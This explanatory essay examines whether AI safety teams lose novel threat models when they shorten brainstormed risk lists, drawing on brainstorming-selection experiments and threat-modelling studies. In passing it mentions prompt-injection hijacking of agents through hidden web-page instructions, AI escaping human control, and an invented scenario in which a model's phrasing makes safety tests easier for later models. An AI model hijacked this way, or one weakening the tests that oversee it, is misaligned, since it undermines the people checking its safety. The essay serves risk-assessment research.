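# Selection bias against novel threat models when AI safety teams shorten a brainstormed list of risks

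## How a long list of AI risks is cut to a short one

AI safety teams, which work in AI companies, government institutes, universities and independent testing groups, try to work out in advance how an AI system could cause harm. A team often begins by brainstorming a list of far more risks than it has people to study, then picks a few for further work, a step called down-selection. In experiments on ordinary brainstorming, people tend to choose ideas that are no more original than the pool they choose from, and sometimes less original. If safety teams choose the same way, they will lose unusual risks at this step. Nobody has yet tested this on safety teams.

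A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and with what damage. An example is a fraudster using a voice-cloning tool to impersonate a company's director and talk an accountant into sending money. "AI could help criminals" is too vague to count. Threat modelling is the work of producing such accounts, and Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* describes it as a structured way to identify, analyse and prioritise risks early. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how AI might bring it about, or start from something an AI model can do and ask where that might lead. The Forum recommends doing both.

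Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, calls it a structured testing effort, often carried out in a controlled environment and with the developers. Threat modelling identifies possible weaknesses, and red-teaming tests for them. For example, a team that suspects a web page could hijack an AI assistant will plant hidden instructions on a page and watch what the assistant does.

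Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories. They conclude that instructions "implicitly bound the harms an exercise can surface". So when a threat model is left off the short list, nobody writes instructions for it, and testing will probably find nothing about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, warns that failing to find risks does not mean they are low, though people can easily mistake a lack of findings for good news.

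### From the brainstorm to the short list

It takes a minute to write a risk down and much longer to study it. A single red-teaming engagement runs from thirty minutes to two weeks in the material that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, and one engagement rarely settles anything for good. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that evidence from red-teaming applies to one model and soon goes out of date. Meanwhile the supply of risks has no obvious end. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 1,725 of them from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), researchers generated 8,356 risk scenarios about AI agents in the workplace alone. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or an email account.)

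Teams usually generate, merge, screen, score, choose and assign risks, though they use other names for these steps and often do two at once.

Safety engineers have long used structured brainstorms to identify risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes two. In a hazard identification session, held early in a project, the group names hazards and the events that could trigger them. In the structured what-if technique, the group works through guidewords such as "timing" or "amount" and asks "what if" about each. The results go into a risk register, a document that ideally also records the assumptions behind each entry.

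Merging combines entries that describe the same thing. The workplace researchers reduced their thousands of scenarios, plus 233 real failures and incidents, to 15 categories with 44 subcategories. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated just 24 risks. No panel could carefully rate thousands of entries, so merging is hard to avoid. But an unusual way of causing a familiar harm can be filed under that harm, and the novel part is then lost before anyone has judged it.

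Screening removes candidates that fail some minimum condition. Murray and colleagues are unusually open about how they did this for cyberattacks. They crossed types of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 combinations with their example categories. They then favoured scenarios that had been common in the past and removed implausible ones, such as hobbyist hackers attacking well-guarded defence targets. Favouring historically common scenarios works against novel ones almost by definition. They seem to have recognised this, because they also kept "a few novel aspects" for diversity and asked which attacks AI might make possible for the first time. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), gives results for nine scenarios.

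Teams then score the remaining risks, normally for how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) distinguishes identification, which uncovers possible harms, from assessment, which quantifies them to set priorities. The separation is less clean in practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, a developer compiles a list of risks, analyses their characteristics and decides which are "systemic" before estimating their probability and severity. A risk can therefore drop out before anyone has formally scored it, while a few risks that the code specifies by name stay in regardless.

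The team then fills the short list, typically from the top of the ranking down, and assigns each chosen threat model to someone with time to work on it. The work may be a new test, a red-teaming exercise or a safeguard. One developer promises in its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), to design new assessments whenever threat modelling identifies new catastrophic outcomes or scenarios. The remaining candidates stay in the register, if the team keeps one.

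### What makes a threat model novel

A novel threat model has no close precedent in past incidents, standard risk lists or existing tests. A team can check each of these, but each check can fail in a different way.

A team can look for past incidents in public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Ziosi and colleagues caution that many such databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may overrepresent whatever drew public attention. A search that finds nothing may only mean that nobody reported the case. Ziosi and colleagues also list systematically identifying events with no historical precedent as one of the field's open problems.

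Standard risk lists are easier to search, but any one of them has large gaps. According to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, the average framework in the first version of the AI Risk Repository mentioned 34% of the 23 risk subdomains, and the most comprehensive mentioned 70%. A risk missing from one list may still appear on another, so a team should search a pooled list. The study of workplace agents shows how to do this at scale. The researchers had a language model match each generated scenario to the closest category in an existing taxonomy, marked those without a suitable match, and reviewed the recurring themes among them by hand. Asking for the closest category is the weak point, because a model that accepts loose matches will fit almost any scenario into the taxonomy.

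The search for existing tests means checking whether there is a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for scoring models) or another evaluation that would detect the harm. A missing test is only weak evidence that a risk is novel. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) took five risks from IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a published catalogue, and found that several had no available benchmark. Those risks were not novel, because they were already on a standard list.

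The checks can give different results for important cases. The Frontier Model Forum calls threats from autonomous AI behaviour "entirely novel" and says they lack established assessment frameworks, but it also lists them among the areas where developers are converging. Under the definition used here, a threat model is novel only if none of the three checks turns up anything, so these threats are not novel.

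A risk that is novel in one year's brainstorm can also be a routine test by the next, so the label "novel" needs a date. In Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the company's red team used a narrower definition. It called a failure novel if it was unique to agents and nobody had observed it in other generative AI systems, such as a failure in the communication between agents. About thirteen months later, in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), Microsoft added seven categories and told red-teamers to treat them as mandatory.

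### Forty risks and eight places

Suppose a team has recorded 40 distinct candidate risks. It has run the three checks, and 10 of the 40 are novel. It has the staff to study 8.

The 30 familiar candidates include a model helping someone build a biological weapon and a model helping criminals carry out cyberattacks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists both among the common threat models at major developers. Another familiar candidate is a web page with hidden instructions that take over an agent.

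The novel risks look odder. In one, two monitoring systems from different suppliers watch the same network, and each learns to dismiss the other's alarms as noise, until both stay quiet in a real emergency. In another, hospital staff gradually change how they write notes because an AI summariser handles some phrasings better, and details that don't fit those phrasings disappear from patients' records. In a third, a model helps write safety tests, and its habits of phrasing make them slightly easier for later models from the same family, though nobody intended this and no single test looks wrong. These examples are invented, and the team is assumed to have found no close precedent for any of them.

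If the team drew its 8 places at random, it would keep 2 novel candidates on average, since a quarter of the long list is novel and a quarter of 8 is 2. Suppose it actually keeps 1. The survival ratio compares the two shares:

survival ratio = (novel share of the short list) ÷ (novel share of the long list) = (1/8) ÷ (10/40) = 0.5

A ratio of 1 means the team kept as many novel candidates as expected by chance, 0 means every novel candidate was cut, and anything above 1 means the team favoured novel candidates. With 8 places, the ratio can only change in steps of 0.5, so one person changing their mind about one candidate could move it from 0.5 to 1.

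### Chance, justified discount and bias

A ratio of 0.5 looks bad, but there are three quite different ways to arrive at it.

The team may have kept so few novel candidates by chance. A random draw would keep two on average, but about a third of such draws would keep one or none. Chance becomes a less likely explanation if the same shortfall appears over more selections or in longer lists.

The team may also have been right to prefer familiar threats. A threat often seems strange because some step in it would not work. A familiar threat has usually occurred in an incident or succeeded in a test, and a novel one by definition has not. Discounting novel threats is then a justified way to use scarce time. Some evidence supports such a discount. After a year of testing agents, Microsoft reported that its findings had confirmed some predictions in its earlier, largely forward-looking taxonomy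 and falsified others. The findings also included failures that nobody had anticipated, so a forecast can err by omission too. Microsoft's post does not count the cases on each side, so it does not show how large the discount should be.

Bias is any loss beyond that discount that chance does not explain. It can arise even if no one dislikes new ideas. For example, raters may give low likelihood scores to threats they find hard to imagine, or a form may require a past example, which a novel threat cannot have.

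The survival ratio cannot separate bias from a justified discount. To see why, imagine a perfect judge who knows which of the 40 threats are real, in the sense that they could happen roughly as described. The judge fills the 8 places at random from the real ones and pays no attention to novelty. Say that 18 of the 30 familiar threats are real. How many novel ones the judge keeps depends on how many of those are real:

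| Real threats among the 10 novel ones | Novel threats the judge keeps, on average | Judge's survival ratio | A team that keeps 1 has kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | half as many as the judge |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.57 | about as many as the judge |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.21 | more than the judge |

The team's survival ratio is 0.5 in every row. If that ratio recurred so often that luck was no longer a good explanation, it would point to a strong bias against novel threats in the top row, almost none in the middle row, and a bias in their favour in the bottom row. Which row applies depends on the share of novel threats that are real, and that share can't be inferred from the survival ratio.

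A good judge would also keep more novel threats than the table shows if the real ones among them would do more damage, or if nobody else is studying them. Microsoft argues that impact should set priority and that multiplying it by a low likelihood creates pressure to dismiss severe risks. It reasons that something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a system used worldwide. This is a good argument against discounting a threat because it is rare, but it is weaker when the doubt is whether the mechanism exists at all, since no amount of use will produce a failure that cannot happen. Novel threats often raise that doubt, so some discount is still justified.

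To decide how large the discount should be, the team would need to know how many of its novel candidates were real. It will not learn this from its ordinary work, because it studies only the candidate it kept and not the other nine.

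## What people choose after a brainstorm

In an experiment, psychologists can keep the whole brainstormed list, have judges score every idea on it, and compare the ideas people picked with the rest. A safety team cannot do this in its ordinary work. Several research groups have run such experiments on everyday brainstorms about teaching, health or new products.

In the 1950s, Alex Osborn, the advertising agent who invented brainstorming, told people to produce as many ideas as possible without criticizing any. He believed that a longer list would contain more good ideas, and that people would then be more likely to choose a good one. Rietzschel (2005), a doctoral dissertation titled *From Quantity to Quality*, found solid support for the claim that longer lists contain more good ideas. The number of ideas on a list correlated with the number of good ones at .69 in one study and .82 in another,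 where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Hardly anyone had tested whether people then chose the good ideas.

The judges in these experiments usually score each idea on originality (how unusual and innovative it is) and feasibility (how easily someone could carry it out). A good idea scores high on both. Many of the experiments compare interactive groups, whose members brainstorm together, with nominal groups, in which the same number of people work alone and the experimenter pools their ideas. Nominal groups produce far more ideas, mainly because members of interactive groups have to wait their turn to speak and forget ideas while they wait.

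### No better than a lottery

Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *Productivity is not enough*, asked 138 students at the University of Amsterdam how their own psychology department could improve its teaching. The students worked in threes, either together or in separate rooms, and then picked and ranked the four best ideas, again either together or alone. Four groups had members who did not follow the instructions, which left 42 to analyse. A trained rater scored all the ideas from 1 to 5 without knowing which kind of group each came from. Using hypnosis to help students concentrate scored high for originality, and teaching in smaller groups scored low.

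Nominal groups produced about 57 ideas each and interactive groups about 27. The researchers counted an idea as good if it scored above average for both originality and feasibility. The nominal groups had about 13 good ideas each and the interactive groups about 4, but their favourite ideas were of equal quality. Across all 42 groups, the number of good ideas on a group's list had almost no correlation with the originality of its favourites (.02) or with their feasibility (.09).

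Choosing at random would produce the same pattern. Three ideas picked at random will on average be as original as the list as a whole, however long it is. A good judge gains from a longer list, because the best idea among 57 is usually better than the best among 27. The students' results looked like random choice. Lists with higher average originality led to more original favourites (a correlation of .32), but longer lists did not.

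The students did have reasons for their choices, though. Video recordings show many of the groups discussing particular complaints about teachers and classes. In a follow-up, 30 students chose from ready-made lists, and again their picks were about as original and feasible as the list as a whole, whether or not the instructions named those two criteria. These students reported choosing ideas that they would like the department to adopt. So the choices were at chance level on the rater's scales, but the students may have chosen very well by their own criteria, such as how much an idea mattered to them.

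The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the nominal groups. Each member chose only from their own ideas, about a third of the group's 57, so nobody saw the long list that was supposed to help. Rietzschel acknowledges this and suspects that pooling the ideas would have made no difference because people chose so poorly, but did not test this.

Choosing at chance level is fairly harmless to unusual ideas, because it means a survival ratio of about 1, but it wastes the effort of choosing. The students still seemed satisfied with the ideas they chose. On a nine-point scale, interactive groups rated their satisfaction at 7.4 and nominal groups at 6.6. A team's satisfaction with its short list is therefore poor evidence that it chose well.

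### Choosing against originality

Original ideas did worse in a later experiment in the dissertation. Rietzschel put 148 Utrecht University students in pairs and asked them what people can do to improve or maintain their health. The pairs had twenty minutes to produce ideas, together or in separate rooms, and then chose the four best. Most pairs had first answered questions about nutrition or hygiene, which changed the ideas they produced but not how they chose.

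Among the 74 pairs, average originality fell from 2.04 on the list to 1.68 among the picks, while feasibility rose from 4.22 to 4.37. Picking at random would have left both averages roughly unchanged and would almost never produce a fall in originality this large across so many pairs, so the students must have been passing over the more original ideas. The drop of 0.36 on a five-point scale is as large as the standard deviation of the pairs' lists, a measure of how far a typical list lay from the average.

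| Experiment | Originality of the list | Originality of the picks | Feasibility of the list | Feasibility of the picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching, interactive groups | 1.40 | 1.55 | 3.94 | 3.77 |
| Teaching, nominal groups | 1.56 | 1.50 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Health, all pairs | 2.04 | 1.68 | 4.22 | 4.37 |

None of the changes in the two rows about teaching is large enough to rule out luck.

Rietzschel calls the general pattern a "bias against originality", but adds that it could equally be called a bias in favour of feasibility, held by people who think original ideas are hard to carry out. In the health experiment they had reason to think so, since pairs with more original lists had much less feasible ones (a correlation of −.89). But a preference for feasible ideas probably does not explain the whole fall in originality. If ideas within a list followed the same pattern as whole lists,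 a rise of 0.15 in feasibility would go with a fall of about 0.1 in originality, and the actual fall was more than three times that. This calculation is rough, because single ideas may not vary as whole lists do, but it suggests that the students also wanted something else from an idea, perhaps effectiveness, which nobody scored.

Rietzschel's examples of highly conventional health ideas are quitting smoking and eating more fruit and vegetables, and both are excellent advice. A student asked to name the best ways to stay healthy makes no mistake by picking these over something more inventive. So the experiment shows that original ideas were lost, but not how much of that loss came from bias and how much from good reasons to rate those ideas lower.

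The subject of health may have encouraged conventional choices, as Rietzschel suggests, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Two further experiments in the dissertation returned to the question about teaching. When the instructions asked for the best ideas, people's choices were about as original as a random pick from the list in one experiment and less original in the other. Across the dissertation's experiments, people never chose ideas that were clearly more original than the list's average unless the instructions asked for creativity or originality.

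The 40 risks can illustrate how a loss like the one in the health experiment could affect a short list. Suppose a judge gives each of the 10 novel risks a 4 for originality and each of the 30 familiar ones a 1.39. The long list then averages 2.04, like the health ideas. A short list of 8 also averages 2.04 if it has 2 novel risks, but 1.72 if it has only 1, which is close to the 1.68 of the students' picks. The team would therefore keep about one novel risk where random selection would keep two on average, a survival ratio of about 0.5. This result depends on the invented scores. If the novel risks scored 5, the same fall from 2.04 to 1.68 would leave about 1.3 of them on average.

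### Letting groups see the whole list

Two other experiments avoided the teaching experiment's weakness by letting nominal groups choose from their pooled ideas. In Faure's experiment, published in 2004, people brainstormed together or alone. Each member then picked five favourites from everything the group had produced, and the members met to agree on the best three. An idea counted as original if fewer than 10% of the groups had mentioned it. Nominal groups produced more ideas and more original ones, as usual, but their final choices were no better than the interactive groups' choices. This fits Rietzschel's suspicion that pooling would not have helped.

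Putman and Paulus got a different result in an experiment published in 2009, which Rietzschel describes from a 2003 version. Groups of three picked what they thought were the five best ideas from their lists. Groups whose members had brainstormed alone picked more original ideas than groups that had brainstormed together, but their lists were also more original to begin with, so they may not have been better at choosing. To measure skill at choosing, Putman and Paulus divided the average score of a group's five picks by the average score of the five highest-scoring ideas on its list. Both kinds of group had ratios between .60 and .70.

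Such a ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the average originality of the whole list. Suppose that a group's five most original ideas average 4 and its picks average 2.6, a ratio of .65. If the whole list also averages 2.6, the group has done no better than chance. If the list averages 2, the group has chosen fairly well, and if it averages 3, the group has favored less original ideas. Rietzschel also found the ratio difficult to interpret, and adds that Faure reported no measure of how well the groups chose from the ideas they had.

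Later summaries are more definite. *A Systems Model of Ideation* (Ahn, 2022) cites both experiments and the one about teaching among many that found no evidence that groups can pick out their best ideas better than chance. The experiment about teaching supports this directly, because it compared the picks with the average of the list. If Rietzschel's account of Faure and of the early version of Putman and Paulus is right, those two support it much less, because neither reported that comparison.

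### Groups that seemed to choose well

Ahn also points to a growing body of evidence that people can choose well. Ahn cites, among other works, *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010), in which 44 students from a product design course invented sports products and products for student rooms. The students worked in groups of four. On one task they worked as a team for 30 minutes. On the other they worked alone for 10 minutes and together for 20, which the researchers call a hybrid. Each group then had five minutes to agree on a ranking of its five best ideas.

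The scoring was much more thorough than in the Dutch experiments. At least 20 business students rated the business value of each of the 443 ideas from 1 to 10, and at least 44 potential customers rated how likely they would be to buy each product. The hybrid groups' own rankings agreed slightly with these outside ratings, with correlations of .16 for business value and .18 for purchase intent. The teams' correlations were .08 and .10, too weak to distinguish from zero. Girotra and colleagues conclude that hybrid groups judge their ideas better than teams do, though they call both poor at it in absolute terms. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From*, Terwiesch says that brainstorming groups "are very bad at evaluating ideas".

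Even the advantage of the hybrid groups is doubtful. The published p-values imply that the hybrid correlations were calculated from about 230 ranked ideas and the team correlations from about 48. With so few team ideas, chance could easily produce the gap between .16 and .08.

The averages for the ideas that the groups chose are not encouraging either:

| Outside rating (1 to 10) | Group | Whole list | Five best on the list | Five chosen |
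|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business value | Hybrid | 4.79 | 6.03 | 4.63 |
| Business value | Team | 4.52 | 5.18 | 4.77 |
| Purchase intent | Hybrid | 4.93 | 6.20 | 4.95 |
| Purchase intent | Team | 4.58 | 5.30 | 4.63 |

Hybrid groups had excellent ideas on their lists and mostly failed to choose them. Their picks beat the teams' picks on purchase intent, but by about as much as their full lists beat the teams' full lists. On business value, the hybrid groups' picks were slightly worse than their own average idea, while the teams' picks were slightly better than the teams' average. The researchers estimated these averages in separate analyses, so small differences between columns mean little. Even so, there is no sign in the table that hybrid groups chose better than chance.

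The experiment also cannot show what happened to unusual products. Two graduate students rated the ideas for novelty, technical feasibility and three other qualities, but Girotra and colleagues found all five ratings so strongly correlated that they reported only business value and purchase intent.

Ahn also ran an experiment with hybrid groups and found a clearer improvement, though in usefulness. People who worked alone first and then in a group chose ideas that were more useful than the ones they rejected, while people who worked alone throughout did not. But a group can choose more useful ideas and still lose its original ones, much as the pairs in the health experiment gained in feasibility.

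Two experiments that Zhu and colleagues published in 2017, described by Wronska (2020) in *People suck at recognizing creative ideas. Here's a way to overcome this*, give better evidence about originality. Participants were given 18 ideas for persuading people to take the train and told to pick 6 that were both original and useful. Those who chose by intuition picked ideas well above the list's average for originality, while those who chose by careful analysis did not. Both groups picked ideas that were more useful than average. Wronska points out that there was no control group, so the experiments cannot show whether intuition helps or careful analysis does harm. They do show that people can do better than chance at picking original ideas.

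### How far to trust these results

The results of these experiments are hard to combine. *A Systematic Review of Creativity Evaluation and Creativity Selection Measurement Tasks* (2024) found many ways of measuring how well people evaluate and select ideas, and no agreement among researchers on how to do it. Rietzschel compared the chosen ideas with the average idea, Putman and Paulus compared them with the best available ones, and Girotra and colleagues correlated rankings. When two of these experiments get different results, the groups may have chosen differently, or the researchers may have measured different things.

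Some of the apparent agreement also comes from researchers citing their own work. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a survey of three decades of research, reports that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones, but it bases this on its authors' own experiments. In *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, who also ran the experiment about teaching, start from the premise that the number of ideas is unrelated to the quality of the selected ones.

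Most participants were students who took part for course credit, a small payment or nothing. They made their choices in minutes, and no one was harmed if they passed over a good idea. Professionals with more time and more at stake might do better, but it would be unwise to assume so. Rietzschel cites work by Simonton on creativity in science and literature, which found that people are not very good at recognising their own best ideas and do not get better at it over their careers.

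The samples are also small. With 42 groups, researchers can detect a large difference between the listed ideas and the chosen ones but may miss a modest one, so the chance-level result in the experiment about teaching doesn't rule out some bias in either direction. A bias against originality would have been especially hard to detect there, because the listed ideas averaged only about 1.5 on a scale that starts at 1, and the chosen ideas could not have averaged much lower.

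Finally, all these results depend on outside raters' opinions of the ideas, because nobody carried the ideas out to see which ones worked. In the experiment about teaching, one rater scored the ideas and a second rater checked a tenth of the scores. Rietzschel's example of an unfeasible idea from that experiment is making all course books available digitally, but two decades later many students do most of their reading that way.

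## Whether findings about inventions apply to threats

Unlike the students in these experiments, who chose things they wanted to happen, a safety team chooses things it wants to prevent. A threat can still occur after the team rejects it, whereas a rejected idea for better teaching goes unused. This should make the team more willing to keep a strange candidate, if its members worry about missing a real threat. They may not, because the harm could come years later and fall on other people.

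The originality scale from the experiments is easier to apply to threats than the feasibility scale. An unusual threat is much like an unusual idea, but feasibility could correspond to two different properties of a threat.

### Two meanings of feasibility

A threat could be called feasible because it is plausible, meaning that its steps could really happen, or because it is testable, meaning that the team could easily build a test or a fix for it. This distinction hardly arises with inventions, because the people who judge an idea usually have in mind one organisation that would carry it out. A threat, however, comes from an attacker or an accident, while the team carries out the test.

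Two of the invented examples show that a threat's plausibility and its testability can differ widely. Hospital staff could quite plausibly change how they write notes to suit an AI summariser, since people adapt to software all the time, but a team might have to follow real wards for months to test this. The example of two monitoring systems that learn to ignore each other's alarms sounds more far-fetched, yet a team could test it within days by connecting two such systems in a laboratory. Which example a team keeps would therefore depend on whether it prefers plausible threats or testable ones.

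The two preferences also lead to losses of different sizes. Suppose the 40 risks divide as follows:

| | Plausible and testable | Plausible, hard to test | Implausible but testable | Implausible and hard to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 familiar threats | 16 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 novel threats | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If the team fills its 8 places at random from the 24 plausible threats, it keeps 2 novel ones on average, a survival ratio of 1. If it fills them from the 28 testable threats, it keeps about 1.1 novel ones, a ratio of 0.57, and only half of those are plausible. If it requires both properties, it keeps about 0.9. These figures are invented, but there is reason to expect few novel threats to be testable. A novel threat by definition has no existing test, so someone would have to build one, but nothing in the definition makes the threat implausible.

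Some of these losses are also easier to defend than others. Discounting an implausible threat is reasonable if the team has judged its plausibility correctly, but a threat isn't harmless just because it is hard to test. A team that can only build tests may sensibly pass over a threat it cannot test, but someone else could still monitor for it after release or restrict the uses that give rise to it.

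In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), safety engineers list the ways each component could fail. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes how the engineers then score each failure for severity, likelihood and chance of detection, and combine the scores into a risk priority number. By the usual convention, a failure that is harder to detect scores higher. An engineer using FMEA would therefore move a hard-to-detect failure up the list, while a team looking for easy tests would probably move it down.

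A little evidence suggests that security experts reject threats because they seem implausible. *Auspex* (2025) describes an AI tool that drafts threat scenarios for software systems. Experts rated most of the scenarios they called false positives as unrealistic too. But the same experts gave both ratings, so the two may reflect a single opinion.

Testability matters more once a team starts to design an evaluation. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) distinguishes a broad category of threat, such as AI helping experts to build cyberweapons, from a risk scenario, which adds details such as the class of target and a precise time frame. Those details are easier to supply for a threat that has already occurred. The team has to work them out for a novel threat, and may drop it before doing so.

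### Why the bias could be stronger for threats

Familiar threats are quicker to judge. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, note that a practitioner may accept SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, after reading a short description, but may have to return to the design documents to judge a more specialised threat. With a deadline approaching, the specialised threat is likely to be at a disadvantage. Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues studied how security experts analyse medical devices in *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*. The title comes from a complaint about lines of inquiry that the speaker was "not allowed to go down". The experts also found it useful to prioritise threats by following a device's normal use, which is sensible but could give a threat that arises from unusual use a lower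 priority.

Some security methods have rules that favour precedent. *strideSEA* (2025) uses the term *threat explosion* for the large number of inapplicable threats that modelling tools can produce. As one remedy, it suggests that a threat may need no countermeasure if no attack exists or can reasonably be surmised. A novel threat has no known attack, so under this rule it may be dropped unless somebody can describe a plausible one. The rule is still useful, because without something like it a team could spend its whole budget on threats that will never happen.

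Uncertainty could add to the bias, because some experiments suggest that people who feel uncertain judge original ideas more harshly. AI safety teams have a lot to be uncertain about. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes comprehensive AI risk modelling as "still in its infancy", and notes that researchers often develop scenario building and risk quantification separately. People who score a threat they did not help write have only the written description to go on, which matters less if they already know the threat.

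Descriptions of threats are often too thin for outsiders to judge. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared two teams in an industrial case study. One team used an ordinary method and documented 27 threats, and the other used a method that steers analysts towards a shorter list and documented 13. The researchers judged all 13 threats on the shorter list correct. They judged 12 on the longer list correct and set aside the other 15 because the team had written too little about them. Because only one team used each method, the difference may have come from the people. Still, outsiders were unable to judge more than half of the threats on a professional team's list, even though the researchers were trying to be cautious about discarding any.

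### Why it could be weaker or reversed

Research on risk perception offers some hope for novel threats. In a 1978 study by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues, people rated 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, for the risk of dying and for nine characteristics, such as newness and how much dread each inspires. The characteristics fell into two main groups. One, later called dread risk, describes how catastrophic, fatal and frightening a hazard seems. The other, unknown risk, describes how new, delayed and poorly understood it seems. Slovic's later work made both ideas famous, and many people have concluded from it that unfamiliar hazards seem more dangerous.

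The evidence supports this only in part. In the 1978 ratings, newness had almost no correlation with perceived risk (.05). Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans, 33 of whom rated the risks. Average risk ratings ran from 17 for food colouring to 77 for handguns. With the other eight characteristics equal, a hazard rated one point newer on a seven-point scale scored about 14 points higher for risk. But a hazard rated one point less well known to the people exposed to it scored about 17 points lower, and newer hazards are usually less well known. A hazard one point newer and one point less well known would score about 3 points lower. When Fox-Glassman and Weber combined the characteristics into the two groups, dread raised perceived risk and unfamiliarity lowered it.

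None of these estimates is very secure, because they come from only 30 hazards and nine overlapping characteristics. The hazards were also poor stand-ins for novel threats, because everyone had heard of them and only nuclear power scored in the newer half of the newness scale.

People who see a hazard as dangerous do not always want something done about it. In 1978, people tended to most want to make safer the hazards they rated riskiest, with correlations of .66 and .75. In the repeat, the correlations were .19 and .25, too weak to distinguish from zero. People rated handguns the riskiest item on the list and on average considered that level of risk about acceptable. So even if an unfamiliar threat alarms a safety team, the team may not keep it on the shortened list. If alarm does help, it would probably help threats that sound catastrophic and do very little for the hospital notes.

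Red teams could have a different reason to favour novel threats, since a surprising find may bring more credit than another example of a known problem. Evidence from ordinary security work gives less support to this idea. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organisations. They report that clients may feel they wasted their money when penetration testers, who try to break into a system with its owner's permission, find nothing wrong. This rewards testers for finding something, and the safest way to do that is to try attacks that usually work. If a familiar attack succeeds six times in ten and a novel one once in ten, the novel find would have to bring six times the credit to be equally attractive.

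Some critics think that AI developers already pay too much attention to exotic scenarios and too little to ordinary harms. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) makes the related argument that a field concerned with every kind of harm from AI would prevent more harm than one that concentrates on catastrophes. This philosophical argument compares imagined research communities and does not count which threats developers actually choose. *What Is AI Safety?* objects equally to confining AI safety to engineering, partly because traditional safety engineering has no analogue for the harms of autonomous AI, so it also supports considering some unfamiliar threats.

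The critics could be right about exotic scenarios even if novel threats fare no better. An AI system that escapes human control sounds exotic to most people, but it is a standard risk rather than a novel one. The invented novel threats are fairly mundane, involving missed alarms, incomplete patient records and safety tests that are slightly too easy. A team could give too many places to well-known catastrophes and too few to mundane novel threats, so the critics and the people worried about novelty could both object to the same short list.

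### Experiments with threats and hazards

Most of the nearest experiments measured how well people generate threats. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, had 57 master's students analyse a digital newspaper system with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat such as impersonating a user or making a service unavailable. In the first two years of the study, ten teams each found about 21 correct threats, reported about 5 incorrect ones and missed about 39. The students did not seem to realise how many they had missed. The researchers counted a threat as missed only if it was in the STRIDE catalogue, so overlooking a novel threat did not count against a team. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) also measured how quickly and correctly people generate threats.

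The experiment by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also tested how people generate a list. They taught 21 students FMEA, fault trees (which work backwards from an accident to its causes) and systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which also looks for accidents in which no component has failed. Groups of seven applied the methods to train doors, anti-lock brakes and a collision warning system for aircraft. STPA produced 44% of the safety requirements, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. STPA also took the longest, at nearly two hours. The three shares add up to 100%, so they compare the methods with each other but don't measure how much all three missed. The choice of method clearly affected what got onto the list, but the students never had to shorten it.

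A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) also generates hazards, by applying guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each part of a plant. An experiment that counted those hazards would not show how people choose among them. Horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of future problems, is more relevant because participants often shorten a long list by scoring or voting. But organisers usually ask them for little-known topics, and people who brainstormed about teaching chose differently when the instructions asked for originality. A horizon scan that kept novel topics would therefore not show that a team would keep novel threats when asked for the most likely and most severe ones.

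Mbaka and Tuma ran the closest experiment on discarding threats, as a pilot for a planned study of practitioners. After four and a half hours of training, 41 master's students read about two common software tasks. For each task they received ten threats, five real and five bogus, and selected the ones they considered realistic. Some also received a diagram of the system, advice from a language model, or both.

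| Help available | Real threats kept (of 10) | Bogus threats kept (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and language model | 8.1 | 7.4 |

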